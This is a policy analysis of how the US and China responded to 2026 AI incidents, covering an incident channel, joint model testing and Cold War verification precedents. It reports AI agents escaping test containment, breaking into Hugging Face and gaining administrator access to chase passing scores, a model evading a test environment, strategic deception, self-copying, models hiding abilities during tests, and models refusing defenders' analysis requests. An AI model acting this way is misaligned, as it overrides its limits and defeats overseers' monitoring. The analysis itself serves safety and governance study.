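None of these incidents was a loss of control in the full sense, because people regained control without unacceptable losses. OpenAI stopped the test runs and locked away the model most responsible. Its agents ran on the company's own computers and could not continue without them. Claude's attacks ended when the exercises did.

But OpenAI was slow to notice. One of its teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security staff rebuilt the affected system without understanding what the agents had been using it for. Within days the agents had a new board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs. After the attack on Hugging Face, agents spent another week working through OpenAI's networks. An alert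 exposed them on 19 July, the day they gained administrator access to a research cluster.

The agents were only trying to get a passing score, which probably also limited the harm. Agents with the same abilities and a reason to avoid shutdown could have spent that week preparing to resist it. Because people tend to count a near miss as a success, officials may remember that the alarm worked but forget how late it came.

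### Washington's response

The White House first said it was monitoring the incident (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*). By 5 August it was working with AI companies on safety measures that it kept secret, and lawmakers complained that its strategy was ad hoc (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). The administration had also made an unpublished agreement with the companies about testing models before release.

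*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) calls the resulting arrangement a de facto licensing system and points out that the government had kept two of Anthropic's models off the market for weeks. Restrictions like these cost American companies money, so they are better evidence of official concern than a speech. However, the tightening began in June, before the break-in, and the government may have been more worried about hackers and foreign users than about disobedient models. The rules are also secret, so Chinese officials cannot draw much reassurance from them.

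The statements they could read were less reassuring. On 8 September the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He was reasoning like a player in an assurance game who expects the other side to race, but his statement doesn't show whether he would want a pause if China agreed to one. Bessent also told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety was to make AI companies liable for what they build, which treats the incidents as a problem of corporate carelessness.

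Donald Trump went further on 21 September, the day the UN's scientific panel published its warning about agents. He dismissed fears that "AI is going to kill us" and compared them to environmentalists' complaints about climate change, according to CyberScoop's *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation* (2026). He promised to keep America's lead over China but said the Justice Department would "rein things in" if necessary.

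Eight days later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the accord mentions possible future laws only vaguely, and that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

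Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but called it only "a start". The president's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The outside evaluators may still change what companies do, but the accord gives Beijing only weak evidence that Washington saw a risk of losing control, because a government that saw only negligence in the incidents could have written the same text.

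### Beijing's response

Chinese state media covered the break-in on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible. *前代未聞のAI暴走事故！ 中国製AIが事態の収拾に一役* (2026), in the Japanese edition of People's Daily Online, called the break-in an unprecedented case of runaway AI and compared it to *The Terminator*.

The headline also credited Chinese AI with helping to deal with the attack. Hugging Face had used an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu to analyse the attack, after leading American models refused because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), in the Global Times, focused on this and used the danger as an argument against American restrictions, quoting experts who said that blocking technology could not address global risks.

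In *Who's watching the machines?*, an article in the state-run Beijing Review, Yang (2026) took the danger itself more seriously, calling the attack a "chilling first" and worrying about agents that plan and act without authorisation. All three articles were written for foreigners, so they are better evidence of what Beijing wanted outsiders to think than of what its officials believed.

On 13 September China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could pose serious risks to the country's critical infrastructure. He named Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model built for cybersecurity, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). His warning, as reported, would apply even if the models' owners fully controlled them.

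In a post that observers read as setting out China's terms for the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV attacked Anthropic by name. CCTV wanted the two governments to distinguish real security threats from technological competition. It also asked whether the United States should not investigate its own companies before asking China to restrict its models.

China's regulators had been planning for runaway AI well before July. Their 2024 safety framework said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. Guidelines from May 2026 listed "operational loss of control" among the risks and told developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. The third version of the framework, published in September, warned of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI that might exceed human control. It was also published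 in English, and *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) takes this as a sign that it was aimed at Western readers.

Chinese companies have said less about their own systems. Thorbecke cites a DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, that warns agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks Americans were debating. He suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel those risks too, though he acknowledged the need for balance.

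The closest Chinese counterpart to the American incidents came in August, when Kimi K3, a model from the company Moonshot, got around the limits of a test environment. The report came from abroad. Thorbecke credits it to an American firm, Frontier Security, while The Straits Times says the environment belonged to Britain's AI Security Institute. No Chinese company is publicly known to have disclosed a break-in by one of its own models.

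### Whose problem was it?

The Cold War cases suggested that rivals learn the same lesson from a crisis if it threatens both, both see the threat, and neither can put all the blame on the other. The 2026 incidents best met the second condition, because both governments could read the reports and each could see that the other's press or officials had discussed them. They met the first less well, since the confirmed victims were mostly Western organisations, and the third least well, since the companies at fault were American.

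That allows three readings of the incidents. A government that blames carelessness, as some critics of the UN panel did, can carry on if it trusts its own developers. A government that sees a cyber threat from the other country will want stronger defences and equally capable models. Only the third reading, that advanced agents are hard for anyone to control, gives both governments a reason to hold back together.

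Careless security gave the models the opportunity to attack outsiders, and Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. But Anthropic and OpenAI both found that the models' own tendencies also contributed. OpenAI traced part of the problem to training that had rewarded complicated forms of cheating, while Anthropic could not find a single root cause. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer Claude models still took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The researchers were unsure how well such simulations predict real-world behaviour.

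A Chinese laboratory that trains persistent agents in similar ways could run into the same problem, however good its security. Kimi K3's behaviour supports this, but Beijing can dismiss a finding by American or British testers. If Moonshot published its own investigation, including the unflattering parts, Chinese officials would find it hard to treat the danger as an American failing. American officials would also learn that Beijing had let the company publish it.

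Helen Toner, who runs a technology research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, thinks the Hugging Face attack is the most visceral evidence so far of what losing control could look like. She thinks Americans can influence China by honestly showing what they observe and what they are doing about it. The published reports do much of this. But Chinese readers still have to trust OpenAI's choice of what to release, and an official who thinks American companies exaggerate what their models can do has little reason to trust it.

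### Did the incidents bring about the autumn talks?

In September the two governments held talks about AI and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. The summer's break-ins may have contributed. The Center for American Progress thinks the shock "no doubt" helped leaders see a reason to engage, but it cites no official who said so and was arguing for the talks at the time.

The talks grew out of Trump and Xi's summit in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, and prepared for Xi's visit to Washington. Xi gave his speech about keeping AI under human control on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion and four days before OpenAI said that its models had carried it out. The speech was therefore not a response to rogue agents at OpenAI.

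The American agenda did not centre on loss of control either. In late August Bessent spoke of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. Reuters reported that Washington wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, and had suggested that American and Chinese laboratories could "police themselves" and share information. The July attack could have prompted these proposals, but so could the spread of models that help human hackers.

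Trade gave both sides another reason to meet. American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman called for an end to "unfounded accusations", according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). China wanted relief from American controls on chips.

Observers disagreed about how high AI ranked on Trump and Xi's agenda. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) said that fear of catastrophic risks had put it at the top, while the German Marshall Fund called it one item on a crowded list. Public alarm also had causes besides the incidents, including an open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked Washington to support international efforts to pace AI development.

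The incidents probably influenced what the two sides discussed more than whether they met. It is easier to win support for a channel for reporting AI incidents after a summer with many of them. But scientists had been asking governments to prepare jointly for AI incidents since 2024, so even this proposal may predate the summer. An agenda drafted before 16 July would help show whether the incidents changed what was discussed, but neither government has published one.

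## What can the US-China dialogue and incident channel make known?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks about AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. A rival government can learn of an incident from a company's published report, but an official warning would also show what the other government knows and is prepared to admit. So far the two governments have published only a few sentences about either arrangement.

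### From Beijing to Washington

Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May was the first by an American president in nine years (Fudan University, 2026). He and Xi discussed an official dialogue on AI but did not formalise it (Lim and Kok, 2026). After the plan became public in July, Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand in AI, according to Asia Times (2026). On that reading, the American proposal was not evidence that Washington feared AI itself.

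Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The dialogue was part of the eighth round, which also dealt with tariffs and new councils on trade and investment. The Americans proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security.

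Bessent then told CNBC that he wanted to start discussing protocols so that the two sides could agree on the main AI risks. His examples were runaway agents and non-state actors, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. This came close to asking Beijing to help establish common knowledge of the danger. But in the same interview he blamed the Hugging Face attack on OpenAI's management and said that AI laboratories could slow down whenever they liked. Chinese officials could conclude that he takes runaway agents seriously but thinks a well-run company can prevent them.

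### Two governments, two texts

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published the results shortly before midnight on the last day, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) came out less than six hours later, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) followed within the hour. Kelly and colleagues reported that the summit produced no formal AI agreement, but they published their article a few hours before any of these texts. They were still right in the sense that the presidents did not sign a joint document on AI.

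The American wording below is from IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), which quotes the fact sheet.

| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
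| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Either Xi did not agree to the new term, or his officials ignored it. As with Bessent's account of the Shenzhen agreement, one government announced an agreement that the other did not confirm.

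The two names could also cause confusion in an emergency. A duty officer in Beijing who received a warning of an "SI incident" might think that an American company had built a true superintelligence and lost control of it.

China's separate readout of the leaders' meeting, quoted by Lonergan, adds that "AI must be kept under human control", a point missing from the American text's passage on AI. The Manila Times' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) attributes this point to Xi and contrasts it with Trump's repeated dismissal of fears that AI could threaten humanity. The two governments have therefore jointly acknowledged that AI has risks and that incidents may be serious enough to need a channel, but a government worried only about hackers could have agreed to both points.

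### The exchange due in November

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that the two countries would share methods of testing AI models and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. He also wanted to discuss how to keep human judgement in command of the technology. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan included no commitment to slow AI development.

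China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reports that he asked both countries to put cooperation first and manage their differences, but it attributes all its details about AI to Bessent. China's published summary of the September agreement did not mention model testing or human judgement either. An American official who assumed that Beijing had accepted this agenda would be relying on Bessent's word.

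No public record shows that the November exchange took place, so nobody outside the two governments can say who attended or what they discussed. The governments had not announced a date for it by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi talked about AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. But in Reuters' account of Bessent's remarks after the trip, Bessent described an understanding on military AI and did not mention a session of the dialogue or the incident channel. On 24 November the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the next dialogue as set for that month, in a caption to Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an essay on what the two sides should discuss next.

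Officials may have met privately in Shenzhen, as Bessent said in September they would. Or the White House may count the presidents' meeting as the exchange, since IANS thought the fact sheet was probably referring to that meeting. The talks may also be late. A private session could create common knowledge, but only among those present, and they might not include the officials who would have to send or answer an alert.

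### What an incident channel would need

Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American laboratory and breaks into a Chinese electricity company. Chinese investigators might discover that the attacker was an American model but be unable to tell whether anyone had ordered the attack. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a government could misread a technical failure as an attack. A quick message from Washington might prevent this, but the two governments would first have to agree on five things. Cold War agreements offer an example of each.

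| Requirement | Cold War example | What is public about the AI channel |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an incident | The 1971 US-Soviet accidents agreement covered accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incidents that might involve a nuclear detonation | Only the phrase "AI incidents" or "SI incidents" |
| Threshold | The same agreement applied if an incident could create a risk of nuclear war | Bessent's word "serious" |
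| Staffed contacts | The two governments agreed in 1987 to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow | Nothing |
| Duty to report | The 1971 agreement required each side to notify the other immediately | Bessent's expectation of swift notice |
| Way to check | A 1986 agreement in Stockholm let states inspect each other's military exercises | Nothing |

An incident is harder to define for AI than for nuclear weapons. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what kinds of incident would justify using the channel. An "AI incident" could be a break-in by a runaway agent, a criminal's use of a chatbot, the theft of a model or a software fault at a bank. If the channel covers all of these, a warning about loss of control might arrive among dozens of reports of ordinary hacking. A narrower definition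 could cover only AI systems that keep acting without permission after their operators have tried to stop them.

The attack on Hugging Face shows why the threshold matters. It did little lasting damage and the victim was not Chinese, so a threshold based on harm to the other country would have excluded it. But hundreds of agents had worked together on an attack that nobody had ordered, which would have met a threshold based on behaviour. A behaviour threshold would be more useful for making the danger known, since it would cover near misses before anyone suffered a disaster.

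Contacts need to be available at any hour, understand the technology and have the authority to wake a senior official. They also need practice, which is why operators tested the 1963 hotline every hour. But an AI company will usually notice an incident before its government does, and Lim and Kok point out that the plan gives the private sector no role. OpenAI told the public about its agents' attack two days after it realised how far they had gone, so even with a perfect channel, Beijing could have learned of the attack only about two days before the public did.

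A duty to report incidents would also make silence informative. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 30% chance that a Chinese company will have a serious incident in a given year. If Beijing would report 80% of such incidents, a year without a report should lower Washington's estimate that one occurred to about 8%. If Beijing would report only 10% of them, the estimate should fall only to about 28%. Without a duty to report, Washington could infer little from silence on the channel.

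Finally, the receiving government needs a way to check a warning. A state that had deliberately attacked its rival would have a reason to claim that an AI had escaped. To be credible, a warning would need to include something the rival could test, such as the network addresses the AI was using, records of its actions or a way to block it. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings has suggested starting with technical information that does not reveal sensitive details. Such information could help stop an attack, but it would not prove that nobody had ordered it.

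### Lonergan's case for confidence-building

Lonergan argues that the dialogue and the channel are confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. She thinks they would succeed if they reduced tension and made accidents or misunderstandings less likely to escalate. Judging them as arms control would be a mistake, in her view, because they would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power between the two, and they include no means of enforcement or verification.

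This modest standard suits two countries that both want to win. Lonergan quotes Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" and a Chinese five-year plan that calls for seizing the "commanding heights" of technology. She also notes that China considers AI a possible danger to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. That could make it harder to agree on what counts as an incident. Beijing might want to report a model that spreads forbidden political ideas, which Washington would not consider an incident.

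Measures of this kind can become stricter. The 35 states that met in Helsinki in 1975, including both superpowers, agreed to announce military exercises of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days in advance. Compliance was voluntary, and no state had a right to inspect the exercises. The Stockholm agreement lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops, doubled the notice to 42 days and added inspections that the host country could not refuse. That change took 11 years, however, and AI companies release new models every few months.

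Sun Chenghao, a researcher at CISS, told Lim and Kok that an alert system requires the two governments to accept that both are vulnerable, but not to trust each other first. He thought that agreed contacts, categories of incident and emergency procedures would help to clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, thought the summit's emphasis on working-level contacts could make relations more durable, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

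The first real alert would be much stronger evidence of concern than the agreement to create the channel. Both governments gave up very little by making the agreement. A government that reported its own failure would expose itself to criticism from its rival, and it would have little reason to do so if it were not concerned about losing control.

### Will anyone answer, or call?

China has often failed to answer American calls during a crisis. Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade by mistake. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary, later explaining that Washington had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue. If Beijing sees answering the phone as a favour, it might refuse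 a call when a warning is most urgent.

The two armed forces also agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, and neither published text specifies which of the two would be used for a military AI system that escaped human control.

Both sides also have reasons not to report an incident. A Chinese official who reported an escaped model could expect American officials to use the report to argue for tighter controls on chips. They, in turn, might worry that reporting an incident of their own would reveal how a secret model works. Aviation regulators have faced a similar problem. American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. The two governments could likewise promise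 not to use a report as grounds for new sanctions, though neither could be sure the other would keep its promise.

The officials in charge of the talks are another source of doubt. Bessent and He Lifeng can speak directly to their presidents, and they meet often enough to develop the "habit of talking" that Kelly and colleagues recommend. But they mainly handle trade. China Daily's editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (12 November 2026) supported the AI dialogue but complained that Washington was promoting cooperation while restricting technology exports to China. Four days later, the US Commerce Department tightened the restrictions on AI chips again.

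When trade negotiators run the talks, each side may suspect that the other is raising safety concerns as a bargaining tactic. The US could see a Chinese warning about runaway AI as a prelude to a request for chips, and China could see an American warning as an excuse to withhold them. A dispute unrelated to AI could also harm the dialogue. In September the presidents extended their trade truce by only two months, and Reuters reported that the truce's future would probably depend on their meeting in Miami in December.

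## Could joint testing persuade a rival where reports do not?

A government that receives a warning from its rival has to judge both the evidence and the rival's motive. If its own scientists repeat the experiment, it can stop worrying about the motive. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain kind of AI agent will resist being shut down, and an American company reports a test in which one did. If Beijing expects such a report 90% of the time when the danger is real and 60% of the time when it isn't (because the company wants attention, say), its estimate should rise only to 39%. If a Chinese laboratory's own test also detected a real danger 90% of the time but gave a false alarm only 10% of the time, a positive result would raise the estimate from 30% to 79%.

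Washington might never hear of a test that Beijing ran alone. If the two governments test together, each sees the result and knows the other has seen it. They also have to agree on the method beforehand, which makes an unwelcome result harder to dismiss. Soviet and American scientists jointly measured underground explosions, though they never ran their nuclear winter models on identical inputs.

### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

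A treaty signed in 1974 limited Soviet and American underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Each government estimated the size of the other's tests from seismic waves, but the American formula relied heavily on tests in Nevada, where hot rock weakens the waves. The rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan weakens them less, so a Soviet test looked larger than a Nevada test of the same size. When Americans applied the formula to one of their own tests in Alaska, it gave an estimate of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion.

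Van der Vink and Paine write in *The Politics of Verification* (1993) that the US Air Force corrected for only about half of the difference the data suggested. Between 1981 and 1990, Washington repeatedly accused Moscow of "likely" violations. Van der Vink and Paine both worked for organisations that ran seismic stations with the Soviets, so they had an interest in the dispute. But according to *Verifying a Nuclear Test Ban* (1988), a congressional study also found that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

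In October 1985 Yevgeny Velikhov told Frank von Hippel that Moscow would let foreigners place seismometers around its main test site. The following May the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three stations near each country's main test site. Von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025), in *An appreciation*, recall strong opposition in the Politburo. But on 9 July 1986 the Communist Party's Central Committee backed the project in a resolution, *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA*, and told its propaganda department to publicise it. An American team set up the first station that day, according to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987), a joint paper by American and Soviet scientists.

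The stations recorded ground vibrations less than 200 kilometres from the test site. But the Soviet Union had suspended its tests in August 1985, so at first there were no nuclear explosions to record. When it was about to resume testing in February 1987, it ordered the Americans to switch off their equipment for at least three days, according to The Press' *Soviets to resume N-testing* (1987). The Americans could therefore help confirm that Moscow was not testing, but could not measure a test. That September, the two teams set off three large chemical explosions to find out how sensitive the stations were. They planned similar explosions of up to 15 tons of TNT in Nevada, according to Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Scientists to Work Jointly at A-Test Site in Nevada*.

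The US government was less welcoming. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) says that the government would not let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed American sites unless they also attended a demonstration of its preferred method of measuring explosions. But the project impressed some members of Congress. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding, for a year, all but the smallest nuclear tests, though the measure did not survive negotiations with the Senate. Von Hippel and his co-writers, one of whom had proposed the project, say that the project revived support in Congress for a complete test ban. Governments opened a test ban treaty for signature in 1996, but the end of the Cold War was probably a bigger reason for that than the project.

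### The explosions of 1988

The two governments ran their own test, the Joint Verification Experiment, in 1988. The United States exploded a nuclear device in Nevada on 17 August and the Soviet Union exploded one in Kazakhstan on 14 September, and each side measured both. The American method, CORRTEX, used an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable, and how fast the cable shortened showed how powerful the explosion was. The Reagan administration said that CORRTEX was accurate to within about 30%, and seismic methods only to within a factor of two.

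In Nevada, CORRTEX gave readings of 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. Distant Soviet seismic stations gave 140, which the Soviet news agency TASS said was the planned size. The American negotiator insisted that the test was clearly below the limit. He may well have been right, since the excess was within the method's margin of error. But his government had seen, with Soviet scientists present, that a legal test could look like a violation.

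In February 1990 the US government's report on Soviet compliance no longer called violations "likely", and in September the Senate unanimously approved the treaty. *Lab-to-Lab*, a history of cooperation between the two countries' weapons laboratories, says that the experiment made this possible. Van der Vink and Paine doubt that measurement was ever the main obstacle, and argue that American officials exaggerated the uncertainty because they wanted to keep testing. CORRTEX needs a hole beside the bomb, so it cannot detect secret tests. A former Pentagon official wrote that some colleagues saw this limitation as an advantage because it would delay a complete ban.

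If they are right, joint measurement can settle a disagreement about a number only when both governments want it settled. The Cold War experiments also addressed an easier question than a joint test of AI would. Both governments already knew that nuclear weapons were dangerous and disagreed only about whether the Soviet Union was obeying a limit, whereas the danger of AI is itself in dispute.

### Who tests AI together?

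Government institutes already test AI models jointly through an international network, but China is not a member. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has since dropped "safety" from its name.

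The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ran joint tests in November 2024 and February 2025. The second examined how well models followed safety rules in different languages, according to the network's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). A third exercise tested AI agents. One part used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages to test whether two models would leak sensitive information or help with fraud, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Even in their best languages, the models behaved safely only about 57% and 35% of the time, compared with scores of up to about 99% in the earlier tests of conversation.

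In the other part, institutes from Britain, Australia and the European Union ran the same cybersecurity tests with the same settings, then each changed different settings. Technical faults affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks that the agents failed, so the faults may have caused some of those failures. The institutes cared more about finding such problems than about the scores. Rivals would need to do this work before a joint test, because otherwise each could blame the settings for a result it disliked.

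The list of participants in the third exercise does not include the United States, though the American institute hosted a meeting of the network in December 2025. NIST (2026), the institute's parent agency, said it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. China is outside the network and the United States was apparently absent from its largest test, so neither government has learned much from the exercises about what the other has seen.

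Chinese laboratories have independently repeated some Western findings. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 models in seven areas of risk. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an article in *Foreign Affairs*, says the laboratory found signs that several models might deceive people strategically, which matched what leading American developers had reported. In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University had reported that two freely available models could copy themselves, an American one in 50% of trials and a Chinese one in 90%. An official in Beijing who distrusts American companies has less reason to dismiss results from Chinese laboratories.

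Scientists from both countries also helped to write the Singapore Consensus on research priorities, first published in 2025. It divides the work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. It argues that rivals can share some research because an accident would harm them all. The document could help the two governments choose what to test, but it does not commit either of them to running a test.

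### What rivals could share safely

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider four ways cooperation could backfire. It could make AI more powerful everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets about other sensitive technology, or give a rival a chance to commit sabotage. They examine these risks in four areas of research.

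| Area | A danger of sharing | A safer place to start |
|---|---|---|
| Verification (ways to check claims about AI) | Inspectors learn about a data centre's security, or a partner hides a flaw that lets it fake compliance | Checks on facts that both sides already know |
| Protocols (agreed procedures and standards) | A state shapes the standards to suit its own companies | A common definition of an AI incident |
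| Infrastructure (shared software and computing power) | A partner uses it to build more powerful AI | General software for running tests |
| Evaluation (measuring what models can and will do) | Methods for bringing out dangerous abilities also improve the model | Research on how reliable tests are |

Bucknall and colleagues judge that cooperation is easier on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluation. Joint testing is a form of evaluation, so it falls in the harder group. A test that draws out a model's most dangerous abilities may be the most convincing, but it could also teach the rival how to build a better model. Testers once found, for example, that models did better on many tasks if told to "think step by step", and developers have since built this instruction into some products.

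Tests for loss of control could partly avoid this problem. The two governments could test whether a monitoring system catches an agent that disobeys, without trying to make the agent more capable. Bucknall and colleagues think that evaluating such systems carries less risk than evaluating models directly. They did not investigate how much good each kind of cooperation would do, so governments can't use their ranking to decide which to try first.

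The *Foreign Affairs* article proposes sharing methods for testing models but not the results. It suggests, for instance, that the two countries discuss how to organise red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave, while keeping their best tactics secret. This is close to the exchange on testing methods that Bessent announced in November. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) proposes bringing more technical experts and America's national laboratories into unofficial talks. Weapons laboratories played a similar part in the 1988 experiment.

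Governments could also agree on a common test, run it at home and keep the results private, which would protect secrets but leave each government unsure what the other had learned. Suppose Washington's own models fail, and it thinks there is a 90% chance that similar Chinese models would fail too and an 80% chance that Beijing ran the test properly. It can then be 72% confident that Chinese testers saw the same danger. But if there is only a 75% chance that the result reached China's leaders, Washington can be only 54% confident that they know. That is below the 64% confidence in Beijing's restraint that it needed in the payoff example.

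Rivals could share warning indicators with less access to each other's models than joint testing would require. The "indications and warning" method that Steven Kelly presented in China comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Analysts list the events they would expect to see before a crisis, then watch for them. For AI, the list might include an agent that copies itself without permission or disables the logging of its actions. Kelly and colleagues did not name any indicators in their account of the trip.

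If both governments agreed on the list before an incident, they would find it harder to draw opposite conclusions from it. A secret list can do harm. In the early 1980s the KGB told its officers in the West to look for signs of a coming nuclear attack, such as lights on at night in government buildings and drives to collect blood. Innocent events could produce either sign, and Western governments could not explain them because they did not know what the KGB was looking for.

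### When the test itself is in doubt

The *International AI Safety Report* warned that a model that can tell it is being tested may hide dangerous abilities. UK AISI recommends realistic tasks partly because they may make a model less likely to notice that it is in a simulation. If a model passed a joint test by hiding what it would do, the two governments could come to share a false belief that it was safe.

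Failing a test is stronger evidence, but scientists can still disagree about what it proves. The Fudan researchers told their models to copy themselves, so the experiment showed that the models could do it, but not that they would try without being told. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute compared research on scheming AI to studies from the 1970s that claimed apes had learned language. They criticised the AI research for relying on anecdotes, lacking proper controls, and describing models as though they had human motives. An official in either capital who did not want to slow down could raise the same objections to a joint test.

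Seismologists could check their instruments by setting off an explosion of known size. The nearest equivalent for AI is to deliberately train a model to misbehave and see whether a test detects the misbehaviour. Both governments could help build the model and agree beforehand on what would count as detection. A test that worked on a deliberately flawed model might still miss the same flaw in a model that had developed it by itself.

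Secrecy about the strongest models may be the hardest problem. The cybersecurity part of the network's latest test used two open-source models, which anyone can examine, but governments have more reason to fear systems that companies have not released. A state can sometimes let rivals measure a secret object without revealing its design. In 1989, the Soviet Union let American scientists measure radiation from a real nuclear warhead aboard a cruiser in the Black Sea, despite objections from its leading weapons designer.

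An AI company could similarly run an agreed test on a secret model while foreign scientists watched only the results. But radiation comes from the warhead itself, whereas a company could swap in a weaker model unnoticed. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals work together on audits whose results outsiders can verify. The foreign scientists would also need proof that the tested model was the company's strongest, since a company could choose not to disclose its most alarming system.

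## Could shared alarm make the race worse?

A joint test of AI agents could show two governments how hard such agents are to control, but it could also show each of them how good the other's models are. The first is knowledge of the danger, meaning what advanced AI might do to everyone, whoever builds it, and the second is knowledge of position, meaning who is ahead and by how much. There are arguments that spreading either kind could make the race worse, but an argument against revealing who is ahead doesn't count against warning a rival about the danger.

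### Fear and ambition

Anyone who warns that AI could escape all human control also implies that AI could become immensely powerful. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "attention hazard" for cases like this, where drawing attention to a potent idea increases risk even if the idea is already public. One example is a 1999 memo that the journalist Alan Cullison found on an al-Qaeda computer, in which Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had noticed biological and chemical weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

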